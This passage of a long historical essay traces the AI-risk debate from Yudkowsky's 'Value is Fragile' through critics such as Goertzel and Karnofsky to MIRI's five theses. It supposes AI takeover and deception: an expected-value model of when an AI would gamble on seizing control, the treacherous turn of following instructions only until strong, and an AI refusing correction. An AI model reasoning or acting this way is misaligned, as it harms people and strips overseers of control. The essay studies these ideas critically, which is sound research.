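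AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research, so part of his feedback loop exists, but it won't necessarily lead to runaway progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of progress by human researchers allows AI to add half a unit, which allows it to add another quarter, and so on. The total is two units, so AI has doubled the pace of research but still depends on the humans. If each step produced 0.9 times as much as the one before, progress would be ten times as fast as with humans alone. If each step produced at least as much as the one before, progress would continue without the humans. We can't infer this ratio from the share of code that AI writes, because research also needs good ideas and computing time for experiments. The record favours neither side on this question.

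Hanson expected regulators and customers to delay the use of emulations, which could give people time to respond. But an AI laboratory can use a new model in its own research before releasing it to anyone, as Shulman expected the first company with cheap emulations to do.

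## January 2009: The claim that value is fragile

The debate with Hanson was about how much of the world one AI might come to control. In *Value is Fragile*, posted on 29 January 2009, Yudkowsky turned to what would become of the world if that AI's goals were nearly right. He claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise those morals. He said this claim relied on more of his earlier posts than any other.

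Yudkowsky thought a good future need not look human. He had no problem with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to share, and he expected one if things went right. But he thought it would come about only because somebody valued variety and worked to create it. Without such values, he expected something dull, like a universe tiled with paperclips.

### One missing value

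Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind that had almost every human value but didn't object to repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings of discovery and love without caring whether it had discovered anything or loved anyone. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody enjoyed them, though he wasn't sure that such a mind is possible. He accepted that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but thought that more than one kind of blow could do so by itself. In a 2013 summary of his views, he compared this to dialing nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent similar to him.

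The comparison also shows that something can be fragile without being complex. A ten-digit number takes only about 33 bits to write down, but one wrong digit makes it useless. Complex things can also be robust. A long novel, for example, can lose a few commas with little harm.

Some readers expected any intelligent mind to get bored, since trying new things is useful. Yudkowsky answered that it is useful only up to a point. A machine that wants a million paperclips and knows ten ways to make them will test each method a few times, then use the best one for nearly all the rest. Humans want steady novelty for its own sake, which he considered an accident of evolution. One commenter objected that a paperclip maximizer would not be dull, because it would have to master fusion and learn to take planets apart. The maximizer might be interesting while it solved those problems, but its goal would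 give it no reason to look for new ones afterwards.

In a comment on the post, Hanson asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce values like ours. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky rated how likely an evolved alien species would be to have certain human traits. He gave something like pleasure and pain a high chance, human-style boredom a medium chance and a sense of humour a low chance. For a paperclip maximizer that people had built foolishly, he lowered pleasure and pain to medium and boredom to low. A commenter pointed out that he gave few reasons for these ratings.

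The essay came at the end of a series called *Fun Theory*, in which Yudkowsky asked how much fun there is in the universe and whether people would ever run out of it. One post, *Complex Novelty*, opens with a character from a Greg Egan novel who has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Software that manages his mind gives him a new passion at random intervals, and his previous passion was higher mathematics. He is content, so anyone who thinks his life has gone wrong must value something besides contentment. Yudkowsky thought lasting fun requires learning, and that a mind might have to keep growing to avoid running out of things to learn.

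Even boredom needs a detailed description. In another post, he suggested that people shouldn't tire of breathing, or of caring about conscious beings, but should look for novelty somewhere between the two. *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series, advises anyone inventing a utopia to picture a typical day there after people have got used to it. Streets of gold and no more work sound wonderful to an exhausted peasant, but might not be much fun two months later. These posts make a good case that an enjoyable future has many ingredients, but they give much less reason to think that losing one would spoil all the others.

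### What happens to a good that nobody counts

This is partly a mathematical question. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a model in which a person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot's objective includes only a smaller number, J, of those features. Because resources are limited, the robot eventually can't increase one feature without reducing another.

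In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every feature missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. If a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective, so it would not yet have reached a final state. They note that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", because the theorem doesn't establish how much the person loses.

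The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which is roughly what happens when each feature brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one feature missing from the robot's objective must be able to fall low enough. If both hold, a robot that keeps optimizing a fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, whatever search method it uses.

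A smaller case shows how much depends on these conditions. Suppose an optimizer has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, and only the first earns it any reward. It puts all 100 units into the first. As in Wei Dai's example of friendship and happy lives, the damage depends on how the two goods combine:

| How the goods combine | Best possible value | Value when the first good gets everything | Share kept |
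|---|---|---|---|
| Add the amounts | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Add the square roots | √50 + √50 = 14.1 | √100 + √0 = 10 | 71% |
| Take the smaller amount | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiply the amounts | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 100 × 0 = 0 | 0% |

The square roots represent diminishing returns, and even with them the optimizer keeps 71 percent of the value while ignoring half of what people want. If there were a hundred goods and it ignored only one, it would keep 99.5 percent. If the goods were multiplied instead of added, it would still keep nothing. Having more values therefore makes omitting any one of them less harmful if they are added, but gives an optimizer more ways to lose all the value if they are multiplied.

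In some of Yudkowsky's examples, values do seem to multiply, so that if one is missing the total is zero. Many people would say that a marvellous experience is worth nothing if nobody is conscious of it. But it is harder to believe that a universe full of love, friendship and discovery would be worthless without jokes.

None of the values in the table is negative, because neither good can fall below zero. The loss can be unlimited only if something can keep getting worse. Suppose the ignored good is the health of a river, and each unit of damage to it frees one unit of resources. Total value is the river's health plus the square root of the amount of the first good. If the river's health can fall to −10,000, the optimizer ends up with 10,100 units of the first good and a total value of about −9,900. If it can fall to −1,000,000, the total is about −999,000.

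The table also assumes that the optimizer controls everything. If it controlled only 50 of the 100 units, people could put the other 50 into the good it ignored and lose nothing, even in the multiplication row. If it controlled 90, they could still save 36 percent of the value, since 90 × 10 is 900 and the maximum is 2,500. Fragility is much more dangerous when one system controls nearly all the resources.

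Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot can safely increase the features in its objective if it leaves the missing ones unchanged. Or the person can keep updating the objective, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among studies of how to reduce the danger by limiting optimization power. Both remedies are hard to apply to a superintelligence, which would have to protect features nobody had told it about or keep accepting corrections once it was strong enough to refuse them.

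### Small mistakes that stay small

One way to get a goal slightly wrong is to leave out a value. In *On the fragility of values*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a correct utility function U equal to the smallest of a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. If the programmers forget autonomy, the AI has no reason to raise it above zero, so autonomy, and therefore U, will probably be zero.

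But suppose they get U right and accidentally add a second goal, W, which is always between 0 and 1. An AI that maximizes U + W can lose at most one unit of U, because W can rise by at most one to offset the loss. If one unit is a small part of U, the mistake hardly matters. Armstrong concludes that values are fragile while people are trying to define them but fairly robust afterwards. His result requires the added goal to have a limit, and the extra wish of Dai's alien had none.

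A reader of one of Carlsmith's essays gave a more general version of this argument. Suppose an AI's utility function differs from the true one by at most ε for every possible outcome. At worst, the AI overrates its favourite outcome by ε and underrates the best one by ε, so its favourite is at most 2ε worse than the best. A serious loss therefore requires a goal that is badly wrong somewhere, though it may be nearly right in every situation its makers have checked. Learning values from examples has the same problem as learning smiles from examples.

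A commenter on Armstrong's post used a telephone number to reach the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky's. If you hear twelve digits once and write them down from memory, you will probably make a mistake, but you can copy a number of any length if you write each digit as you hear it and the speaker corrects you. The commenter thought that the fragility came from the plan to load a complete set of values into a machine all at once, and that training, like raising a child, allows for correction. That is a good reason to prefer training, but correction works only while the machine allows it and people can tell when the machine has made a mistake.

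### Would human values drift anyway?

In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), Hanson objects that even without AI, our descendants would have very different values from ours and might be in conflict with older people who were still alive. He argues that human culture is very flexible, that it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

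He had already warned in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a Singularity Institute paper, that preventing this would take global control over who could create descendants with unapproved values. He called such control "value totalitarianism" but admitted it was worth considering. When Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, Hanson complained in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that their reasoning would condemn any descendants changed by selection or training. He doubts that joy is rare among possible minds, that training tells us nothing about what a mind will want later, and that people must exert all their influence at the start.

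One reply to the 2012 comment was that you could also call a computer virus or the design for a nuclear weapon a descendant. Calling an AI a descendant doesn't show that it would have anything in it worth caring about. Human descendants would inherit brains much like ours, and with them pain, affection and probably boredom. Hanson thinks culture makes people almost as pliable as AIs, and says that people who fear AIs more than future humans can't say much about why.

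His objection leaves Yudkowsky with a choice. If descendants with very different values could still have a good future, then a good future can survive quite large changes in values. If they couldn't, stopping AI wouldn't be enough to save the future. Yudkowsky can answer that some changes matter far more than others, but then he has to say which values an AI is likely to get wrong.

### Other people as paperclip maximizers

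Carlsmith's 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism* applies the same worry to people alive today. He first looks for a general argument behind Yudkowsky's examples, and the best candidate he finds is what researchers call extremal Goodhart. Happiness and freedom, discussed above, are an example, since they rise together in ordinary life but can stop doing so under strong optimization. Similarly, a slightly wrong utility function might agree with the right one about ordinary life but rank highest an outcome no better for people than a random arrangement of matter.

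Carlsmith doesn't consider this conclusive, because it leaves open when the two measures will diverge. He also cites the AI researcher Katja Grace, who noticed that Yudkowsky's examples of "slightly different" values each remove a value completely. A machine that learned human values from examples might instead get many of them slightly wrong.

If the argument is as general as it sounds, it also applies between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with bliss that had no connection to reality. By Yudkowsky's standards, their ideal future would be nearly worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But the classical utilitarians' ideal universe is full of bliss, while the negative utilitarians'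 might be empty. Carlsmith extends the argument to the absurd conclusion that nobody can trust even their own future self, because reading a book might change their values a little.

He doesn't believe this, and thinks many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer. One explanation would be that people's values converge on reflection, but he calls this a convenient assumption that nobody has defended. Another is that value is less fragile than the general argument suggests. He adds that people don't normally have to find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. They live together partly because laws, incentives and a rough balance of power stop anyone from optimizing the whole world.

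### Many agents and respect for autonomy

This has led some people to hope that a world with many powerful AIs would be safe. Carlsmith doubts that numbers alone would help. If one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, they may trade peacefully and still have no use for humans. Some of the power has to belong to agents who care about people, or at least to people who can protect themselves.

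A reader replied that Carlsmith's reasoning would make ordinary population growth a disaster. Every birth adds someone with different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few of us would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. The reader saw no reason why living alongside somewhat smarter AIs had to be worse, as long as they belonged to our culture and didn't band together against us. This is a fair answer to the claim that any difference in values is dangerous, but it is less reassuring about AIs that no longer gain anything from trading with people.

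Values can also include respect for other people's values. An AI that cared even moderately about how things went by human standards could have many strange goals and still leave us a good future, especially if it could satisfy most of those goals with limited resources. It might protect people's control over their own part of the world without knowing exactly what they would do with it. Many more sets of values would then lead to a good future, because the AI wouldn't need a complete copy of human values. But its makers would still have to give it that respect, and it would have to recognize what counts as a person and a free choice. It would also have to keep that respect as it learned more and reconsidered its goals.

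### From a worthless future to human extinction

A worthless future and the death of everyone are different outcomes. People could live for billions of years while an AI replayed the same experience in their heads. An AI could also kill everyone and then fill the galaxy with curious, happy beings. That would be a horrifying crime, but the universe would still contain value.

The argument from fragility to extinction also assumes that the AI can defeat humanity, would gain something by doing so, and doesn't care enough about people to leave them alone. In a later essay Carlsmith points out that the gain needn't be large. Suppose taking over the world is worth 1 to an AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and living peacefully with people is worth v. The AI does better on average by trying to take over if its chance of success is greater than v. If it thinks a human future is nearly worthless, with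 v at 0.01, a 2 percent chance is enough, but with v at 0.99 it needs a chance above 99 percent. Fragility can therefore give an AI a reason to gamble, because our ideal future may be worth as little to it as a universe of paperclips is to us. But an AI that was certain to win might take over even if it liked the human future almost as much as its own. Its takeover might not be violent, and if it had exactly the right values, the result might be very good.

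Whether an AI with nearly human values would kill people depends mostly on whether it cares about their survival. Sparing them might take very little of its resources, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Such an AI would kill everyone for so small a gain only if it lacked one of the most obvious human values. A paperclip maximizer is a poor guide to what it would do, because the maximizer's goal is very different from human values. An AI with slightly mistaken ideas of helpfulness and honesty might keep everyone alive and still waste much of the future's potential. The case for extinction requires an AI that gives people's lives almost no weight, and the fragility of value doesn't explain why developers would end up with one.

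## 2010 to 2012: Critics ask the Singularity Institute for its argument

By early 2009 the main premises were all on the blogs, scattered over hundreds of posts. Over the next three years, several people who had read the essays looked for the argument connecting the premises. Some complained that nobody had written it down, some attacked its premises, and some thought the Singularity Institute was the wrong organization to work on the problem.

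### Where was the argument?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research at the institute, which in 2008 had helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build AGI. In October 2010 he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). The "Scary Idea" was his name for the claim that building advanced AGI without a design proven safe would very probably end the human race. Goertzel wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject and still hadn't found a clear logical argument for the claim. He wrote the essay because people who believed it had filled his blog with comments hoping that OpenCog would fail. One of them compared going ahead without being 100 percent sure of safety to committing the Holocaust.

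Readers discussed the essay under a LessWrong post that quoted it. One found it odd that Goertzel had needed to reconstruct the argument, since his version matched what LessWrong had been saying. Another pointed out that the institute could refute his complaint by linking to a well-structured argument, and that if none existed, writing one should be a priority. Someone offered a two-page conference paper. Goertzel's complaint was fair. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in November 2011, later admitted that until that autumn anyone who wanted the basics had to read either the Sequences, which were more than a million words long, or an academic chapter by Yudkowsky.

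Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, had raised a similar problem two months before Goertzel. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, Kruel (2010) said that he didn't have the education to judge the institute's claims and thought it unreasonable to put all his eggs in one basket. Yudkowsky asked whether Kruel had done the reading, and told him to pick a single point where an argument failed instead of listing many small doubts. A commenter said that the claims depended on long chains of reasoning that nobody had written out formally, and asked whether every link was so close to certain that the whole chain was too. The commenter allowed that the reasoning might not be a chain. If several independent routes lead to disaster, one faulty step weakens the case much less, but readers can't check this until somebody writes the routes down.

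The philosopher David Chalmers did write part of it down in 2010, in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis". He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence. Leaving out his time limits, the argument goes:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
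4. So there will be AI++.

Each step holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the system. To support the second premise, Chalmers argued that if people create AI by a method they can keep improving, they can use the same method to go past human level. The argument has the form Goertzel wanted, but its conclusion is only that superintelligence will exist. Chalmers discussed a superintelligence's values separately, and left open whether great intelligence would bring good values.

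### Goertzel's four premises

Goertzel rebuilt the rest himself. He thought the reasoning made sense for anyone who accepted the premises, and then explained why he mostly didn't:

| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, though great intelligence might bring some empathy |
| Human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon lose all respect for them | Doubtful, because human values have changed throughout history and seem fairly robust |
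| Once an AI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself suddenly, and people could hardly stop it | Possible, but very unlikely until an AI has plainly reached the level of a highly intelligent human |
| Unless the AI's design is provably Friendly, such a takeoff will very probably produce one that doesn't respect people's right to exist | Nobody knows yet, and experiments with early AGIs will have to show |

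A LessWrong reader countered the hope about empathy by mentioning human psychopaths, who can be clever without being empathetic. But Goertzel could concede most of the first premise without undermining his argument, since developers don't pick minds at random.

Another reader thought Goertzel had misdescribed the second premise. This reader saw the main danger in getting human values into a machine at all, rather than in roughly human values drifting once they were there. The task is hard, the reader argued, and most programmers will underestimate the difficulty and settle for something crude. Goertzel half agreed, since he called human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting" and thought an AGI would have to learn it by dealing with people. The reader's reply improved the wording of the premise but didn't show that values are fragile.

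Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. He argued that a proof applies to an idealized computer, while a real one obeys laws of physics that people may misunderstand. He also said nobody knew how to define "safety" as a precise goal, and he suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. Yudkowsky later said he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. He thought people would have a chance if they could prove that an AI would keep its goals while rewriting itself, but no chance without any proofs.

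Goertzel proposed instead to build artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of AGI ethics from the results. People could then decide together whether to go further or pause. One commenter on LessWrong remarked that any program would by default crash or run forever unless its makers took steps to prevent it. Another replied that even finished programs nearly always have bugs in the parts nobody has tested properly, so a self-improving AGI would probably have bugs in the part meant to stop it from killing everyone.

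Developers have since followed the first half of Goertzel's plan by building weaker systems, studying them and finding faults, including the reward hacking described earlier. They haven't waited for a solid theory before building stronger systems, and humanity hasn't collectively decided whether they should.

### What AI researchers thought

Goertzel wrote that most futurists who knew the institute's views rejected the Scary Idea, and he named Hanson, Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil as examples. A reader asked for a source on Bostrom, who had urged caution.

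Kruel asked researchers directly in a series of interviews, which Gwern Branwen's *‘x-risk’ directory* dates to between 2011 and 2013. Shane Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. When Kruel asked about human extinction, Legg said that the chance of it soon after human-level AI might be 5 percent or 50 percent, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Legg was not typical, since he had said in 2008 that most researchers dismissed such worries. Kruel chose whom to write to, and could publish only the answers of people willing to reply to a stranger. One LessWrong reader had feared that an early letter from Kruel, which listed a series of absurd-sounding claims, would put researchers off the subject. The interviews therefore show that opinions differed widely, but not how common each opinion was.

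Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, at first assumed that the experts had good reasons for not worrying about AI and hadn't bothered to explain them. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) writes that he dropped this assumption after getting to know people in machine learning. He came to believe that no mainstream field had the relevant expertise, so the experts' silence was weak evidence against the danger.

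### An AI that only gives advice

In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on the blog of GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and it was a shame so many people laughed at those risks, but he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. Over the next two years he developed the best-known objection of the period. He asked why a superintelligent machine had to act at all when it could just tell people what it had worked out.

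Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would do best by some measure, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it with an explanation. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares routes, scores them and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. Deceiving the driver would serve no purpose, because the software has no goal of getting the car anywhere. Karnofsky complained that the institute had published practically nothing on the difference and seemed to assume that any AGI would be an agent.

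He had already tried the idea on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, published their call and the emails that followed, in which Karnofsky sketched a "Google Maps AGI" as a short program:

1. Work out from the user's request how to score outcomes.
2. For every possible action, predict the outcome and score it.
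3. Report the best action and what it would lead to.

Tallinn answered that anyone could turn this into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program that keeps asking for the best action and carries it out. He imagined one that repeatedly asked which data packets to send over the internet in order to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky didn't think reasonable people would connect such a program until they were very confident it was safe. He thought unreasonable people wouldn't bother with a theory of Friendly AI anyway, and he was more afraid of a person using the tool to take over the world.

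Tallinn also distrusted the prediction step, which he compared to a rug with all the problems swept under it. Yudkowsky examined those problems in June 2012. No program can check every possible action, he wrote, so a planner has to find good ones some other way. Computer scientists, for example, took about 30 years to find a method that solves any position of a Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves. A planner that was better than humanity at such problems would seem much less like a map, because it would have to do original research and write its own programs.

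The tool's report is also difficult to design. If you asked Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the full answer would be a tree of billions of positions. Somebody has to decide how the tool will choose which parts to show, and the obvious rules have loopholes. In a commenter's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that he will soon die whatever he does, and he kills himself. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. This is the same problem as with the Outcome Pump, except that here a person carries out the plan.

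The example works only if the tool picks its words for their effect on the patient, a feature Karnofsky's sketch didn't include. He was right that calculating a plan and carrying it out are separate steps, but "just show the user" doesn't yet describe a safe program when the calculation is too big for anyone to read, as Yudkowsky pointed out.

The institute's other answer was that developers have an incentive to build agents. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, pointed out that agents are powerful, so even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might build an agent and destroy the world. Yudkowsky added that a lot of software already acts without human approval. A car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because the delay of waiting for a person would do more harm than the person's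 advice would do good.

### How tools became agents

Early language models looked quite like Karnofsky's tool. They predicted text, and a person read it and decided what to do. Developers then built Tallinn's master program, a loop that prompts the model for the next step, carries out that step and returns the result to the model. By 2026 people routinely let such agents write and run software with little supervision. Branwen had predicted in a 2016 essay, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", that agents would outcompete tools because they are worth more to their users and can learn from what they do.

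So Karnofsky was wrong about what reasonable people would find tempting. He did better on what was possible, since a very capable general system can answer questions without taking any action, and turning it into an agent took extra work. But he had also expected programmers to see a scoring step and a separate display step in the code. He thought a machine could learn general intelligence by trial and error only in a perfect simulation of the world, so people would probably create AGI by working out how humans make predictions and implementing that on better hardware. Developers instead trained networks on enormous amounts of text. Nobody can find those two separate steps inside such a network, so it is much harder to be sure that it is only giving advice.

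### Who was more pessimistic?

Karnofsky's post also attacked the plan to build a Friendly AI. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument that the institute's AI had good goals, he put the chance of a disaster above 90 percent. He thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback and that this one would have none. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers have proved schemes secure and later found a mistake in the proof or in the definition of "secure". He added that even an AI with the right goals might do terrible things because it had a false picture of the world.

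Yudkowsky asked him how he could know that. He wrote that human values have only finite complexity and that the traps, though subtle, are limited in number. If humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and could guess wrong without penalty, he would be "pretty relaxed about the outcome". So in 2012 Yudkowsky himself objected to a 90 percent forecast of doom. This doesn't contradict his later position, because Karnofsky's imaginary builders were far more careful than the real ones Yudkowsky now expects to fail. But his question is worth asking of any forecast that high, including his own.

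Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's scenario needed too many things to be true. He gave more than a 90 percent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless. He reasoned that programmers could judge the intelligence of Apple's assistant Siri only by its helpfulness, so they might build in friendliness along the way. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had raised a similar doubt on the 2011 call. When Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb, Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what people imagined that their attempts to defuse it would set it off.

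Tallinn had made the same complaint about Karnofsky's own forecast, that it depended on several things all being true. As Tallinn understood it, the first AGI had to be a tool, the tool had to have no side effects, and nobody could use it to build another kind of AGI. He put the chance of all three at less than 10 percent, and probably less than 1 percent.

Muehlhauser answered with an argument that had fewer parts. He said that machines will eventually do most tasks and won't necessarily do what people like, and that people can improve the odds and should start now. He said this case didn't depend on a sudden takeoff. An intelligence explosion, for which he cited Chalmers, was only one way the change could be rapid. It could also be rapid if the hardware already existed when somebody worked out the software, because the world might then go from one AI to ten billion as fast as people could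 copy the program.

This was at last a short written argument from the institute, and it answers Goertzel's and Karnofsky's doubts about sudden progress fairly well. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Goertzel had rejected. If machines won't necessarily do what people like, it makes sense to pay some people to study the problem, but it doesn't follow that the machines will probably kill everyone. Muehlhauser also wrote that people who don't try their hardest to build a Friendly AI will "almost certainly" get an unfriendly one, but his four steps don't establish that.

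### Was the institute fit for the job?

The harshest criticism was about the organization. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), the LessWrong member multifoliaterose argued that Yudkowsky's grand claims put people off the whole subject of existential risk, so donating to the institute might do more harm than good. In the comments, multifoliaterose added that the staff tended to dismiss criticism by questioning the critic's credentials, and gave Yudkowsky's first response to Kruel as an example.

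Karnofsky also objected that the institute had few impressive endorsements and had never tested itself by, for example, producing a useful commercial invention. He thought its people seemed to consider themselves unusually rational but had little to show for it, and that they spent most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendly AI. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080.

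Muehlhauser accepted much of this. He reported that the institute had won court judgments against the two former employees who took the money, and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts. It also had a strategic plan and a donor database, both of which he called straight out of a *For Dummies* guide to running a nonprofit. When he first phoned the institute's advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. But he defended the years spent on blogging and on Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, saying the institute had needed to attract donors and mathematicians before it could do much research.

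The organization then changed a good deal. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) reports that the renamed institute was running research workshops and that Yudkowsky was about to write up a list of open problems. In 2014 multifoliaterose added a note to a related 2010 post saying that its criticisms no longer applied.

Most of these complaints have no bearing on whether AI will kill everyone, because a badly run charity can still be right about a danger. The complaint about rationality has some bearing, because Kruel couldn't check the reasoning himself and had to decide how far to trust the people who had done it. Many later readers have been in the same position. Karnofsky thought the Sequences were enjoyable and mostly correct, but he didn't think that writing well about good judgment showed that the writer had it.

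He later moved much closer to the institute's view of the danger. He had once thought the difference between tools and agents might explain why experts weren't worried, but by 2016 he no longer believed this. According to his biography at Clearer Thinking, he now works at Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy and other preparations for highly advanced AI.

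## 2011 to 2025: How the essays were built into the case for near-certain doom

While critics were asking for a written argument, Yudkowsky had begun turning the blog posts into papers. He presented *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a six-page version of a longer paper called "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", at an academic conference on AGI. In it he answered people who proposed a simple design for a safe AI and people who thought constraining an AI at all was wrong or unnecessary. His sources included the tutors' stories about programming students, Hibbard's column and Frankena's list of values.

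One reader found most of the paper familiar but thought it useful to have the material in one place. Another complained that nobody serious still thought a simple goal would be enough. That complaint is reasonable, since an argument against short goals doesn't apply to long or learned ones. But Yudkowsky drew a mild conclusion, that Friendly AI was solvable, though not simply, and that an AI should learn human values in detail and then refine them.

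### Five theses and two lemmas

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) fits Yudkowsky's case onto a page. The five theses are:

- Intelligence explosion: a smart enough AI can quickly gain ability by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing computer time, and will become extremely intelligent before it runs out of such steps.
- Orthogonality: great ability can go with almost any set of preferences.
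- Convergent instrumental goals: most final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones, such as getting matter and energy.
- Complexity of value: even idealized human preferences have no short description.
- Fragility of value: a goal that is 90 percent right doesn't bring 90 percent of the value.

Four of these came from the blog. The claim about instrumental goals owes most to a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and it gives a reason for an AI to kill people even if it isn't hostile to them, which fragility can't do. An AI whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is a galaxy full of happy beings both need matter, and people are made of it. MIRI adds that an AI that loved people wouldn't take them apart for their atoms, so the danger still depends on which goals the builders end up giving it.

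Yudkowsky drew two lemmas, or intermediate conclusions, from the theses. One is that programmers should have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and understood their own thinking better, rather than give it a list of nice-sounding ideas. Bostrom named this approach indirect normativity. If two teams both managed this, it might hardly matter that one was 20 percent kinder than the other.

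The other lemma is that Friendly AI carries a large but bounded extra difficulty. Besides getting the goal right, the builders need to design the AI cleanly enough that it keeps that goal through a billion changes to its own code. Yudkowsky had already set this standard in December 2008 in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his beliefs from the time of the debate with Hanson. Even if each change had only an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would survive all billion changes with probability (1 − 10^−9)^(10^9), or about 37 percent. Raising that to 99 percent would require cutting the risk per change to about 1 in 100 billion. A very capable AI would take this care by itself to protect its goal, but Yudkowsky feared that the explosion might start with a cruder AI that rewrote itself by something like trial and error.

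"Bounded" here means that a good enough project could succeed. MIRI recommended starting the basic research early and giving a careful project some advantage over sloppier ones, perhaps by bringing together the smartest researchers. It worried less about bad people building AI than about nobody knowing how to build one with known, stable preferences. Someone could have accepted all five theses and both lemmas in 2013 and still expected things to go well.

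### A genie that knows what you mean

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought this picture contradicted itself. The psychologist Gary Marcus had imagined an all-powerful computer that maximizes human pleasure by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore replied that a machine that misunderstood a plain instruction so badly would misunderstand everything else just as badly, including which way to point a weapon, and would never become powerful. Hibbard had made much the same argument about smiley faces.

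In "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" (2013), Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, agreed that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant, but argued that knowing wouldn't make it care, as in the Pebblesorter parable. He didn't think programmers could solve this by telling the AI to adopt the goal they really meant once it was clever enough to work that out. They would have to code this instruction into the seed AI, the early version that improves itself, before it was clever enough to understand it. They would therefore have to spell out imperfect signs of a good goal, and the seed would turn itself into whatever matched them. This argument assumes that the machine is given its goal before it can understand what its makers mean, which was natural to assume when people expected to write the first version by hand.

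Bensinger also expected machines to gain ability before goodness. Ability is useful for nearly any purpose, and a machine can build it up gradually because better reasoning gets better results. It is much harder to set up a process that rewards a machine for better answers to moral questions.

Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, agreed with Loosemore that the dopamine drip scenario is very unlikely. He imagines programmers training an AI on harder and harder instructions, starting with putting a red block on a green one. An AI that interpreted instructions so perversely would fail at easy tasks, and people would notice long before it could put anyone on a drip. This argument answers the literal scenario, but it doesn't rule out an AI that follows instructions well only for as long as it needs to.

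Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought this possibility, which he called the treacherous turn, to a much wider audience. Like Bensinger, Bostrom didn't expect an AI to be safe just because it understood its makers. He thought human values were too complicated to program directly, given that philosophers can't agree on how to define happiness even in ordinary words. The builders would have to give the AI its values some other way.

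### Learning values instead of writing them down

The institute also worked on this problem for the next few years. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) explained it to general readers and cautioned that worrying about superintelligence didn't mean expecting it soon. MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), by Nate Soares, was milder than the five theses. Its last claim was only that highly intelligent AI wouldn't be beneficial by default.

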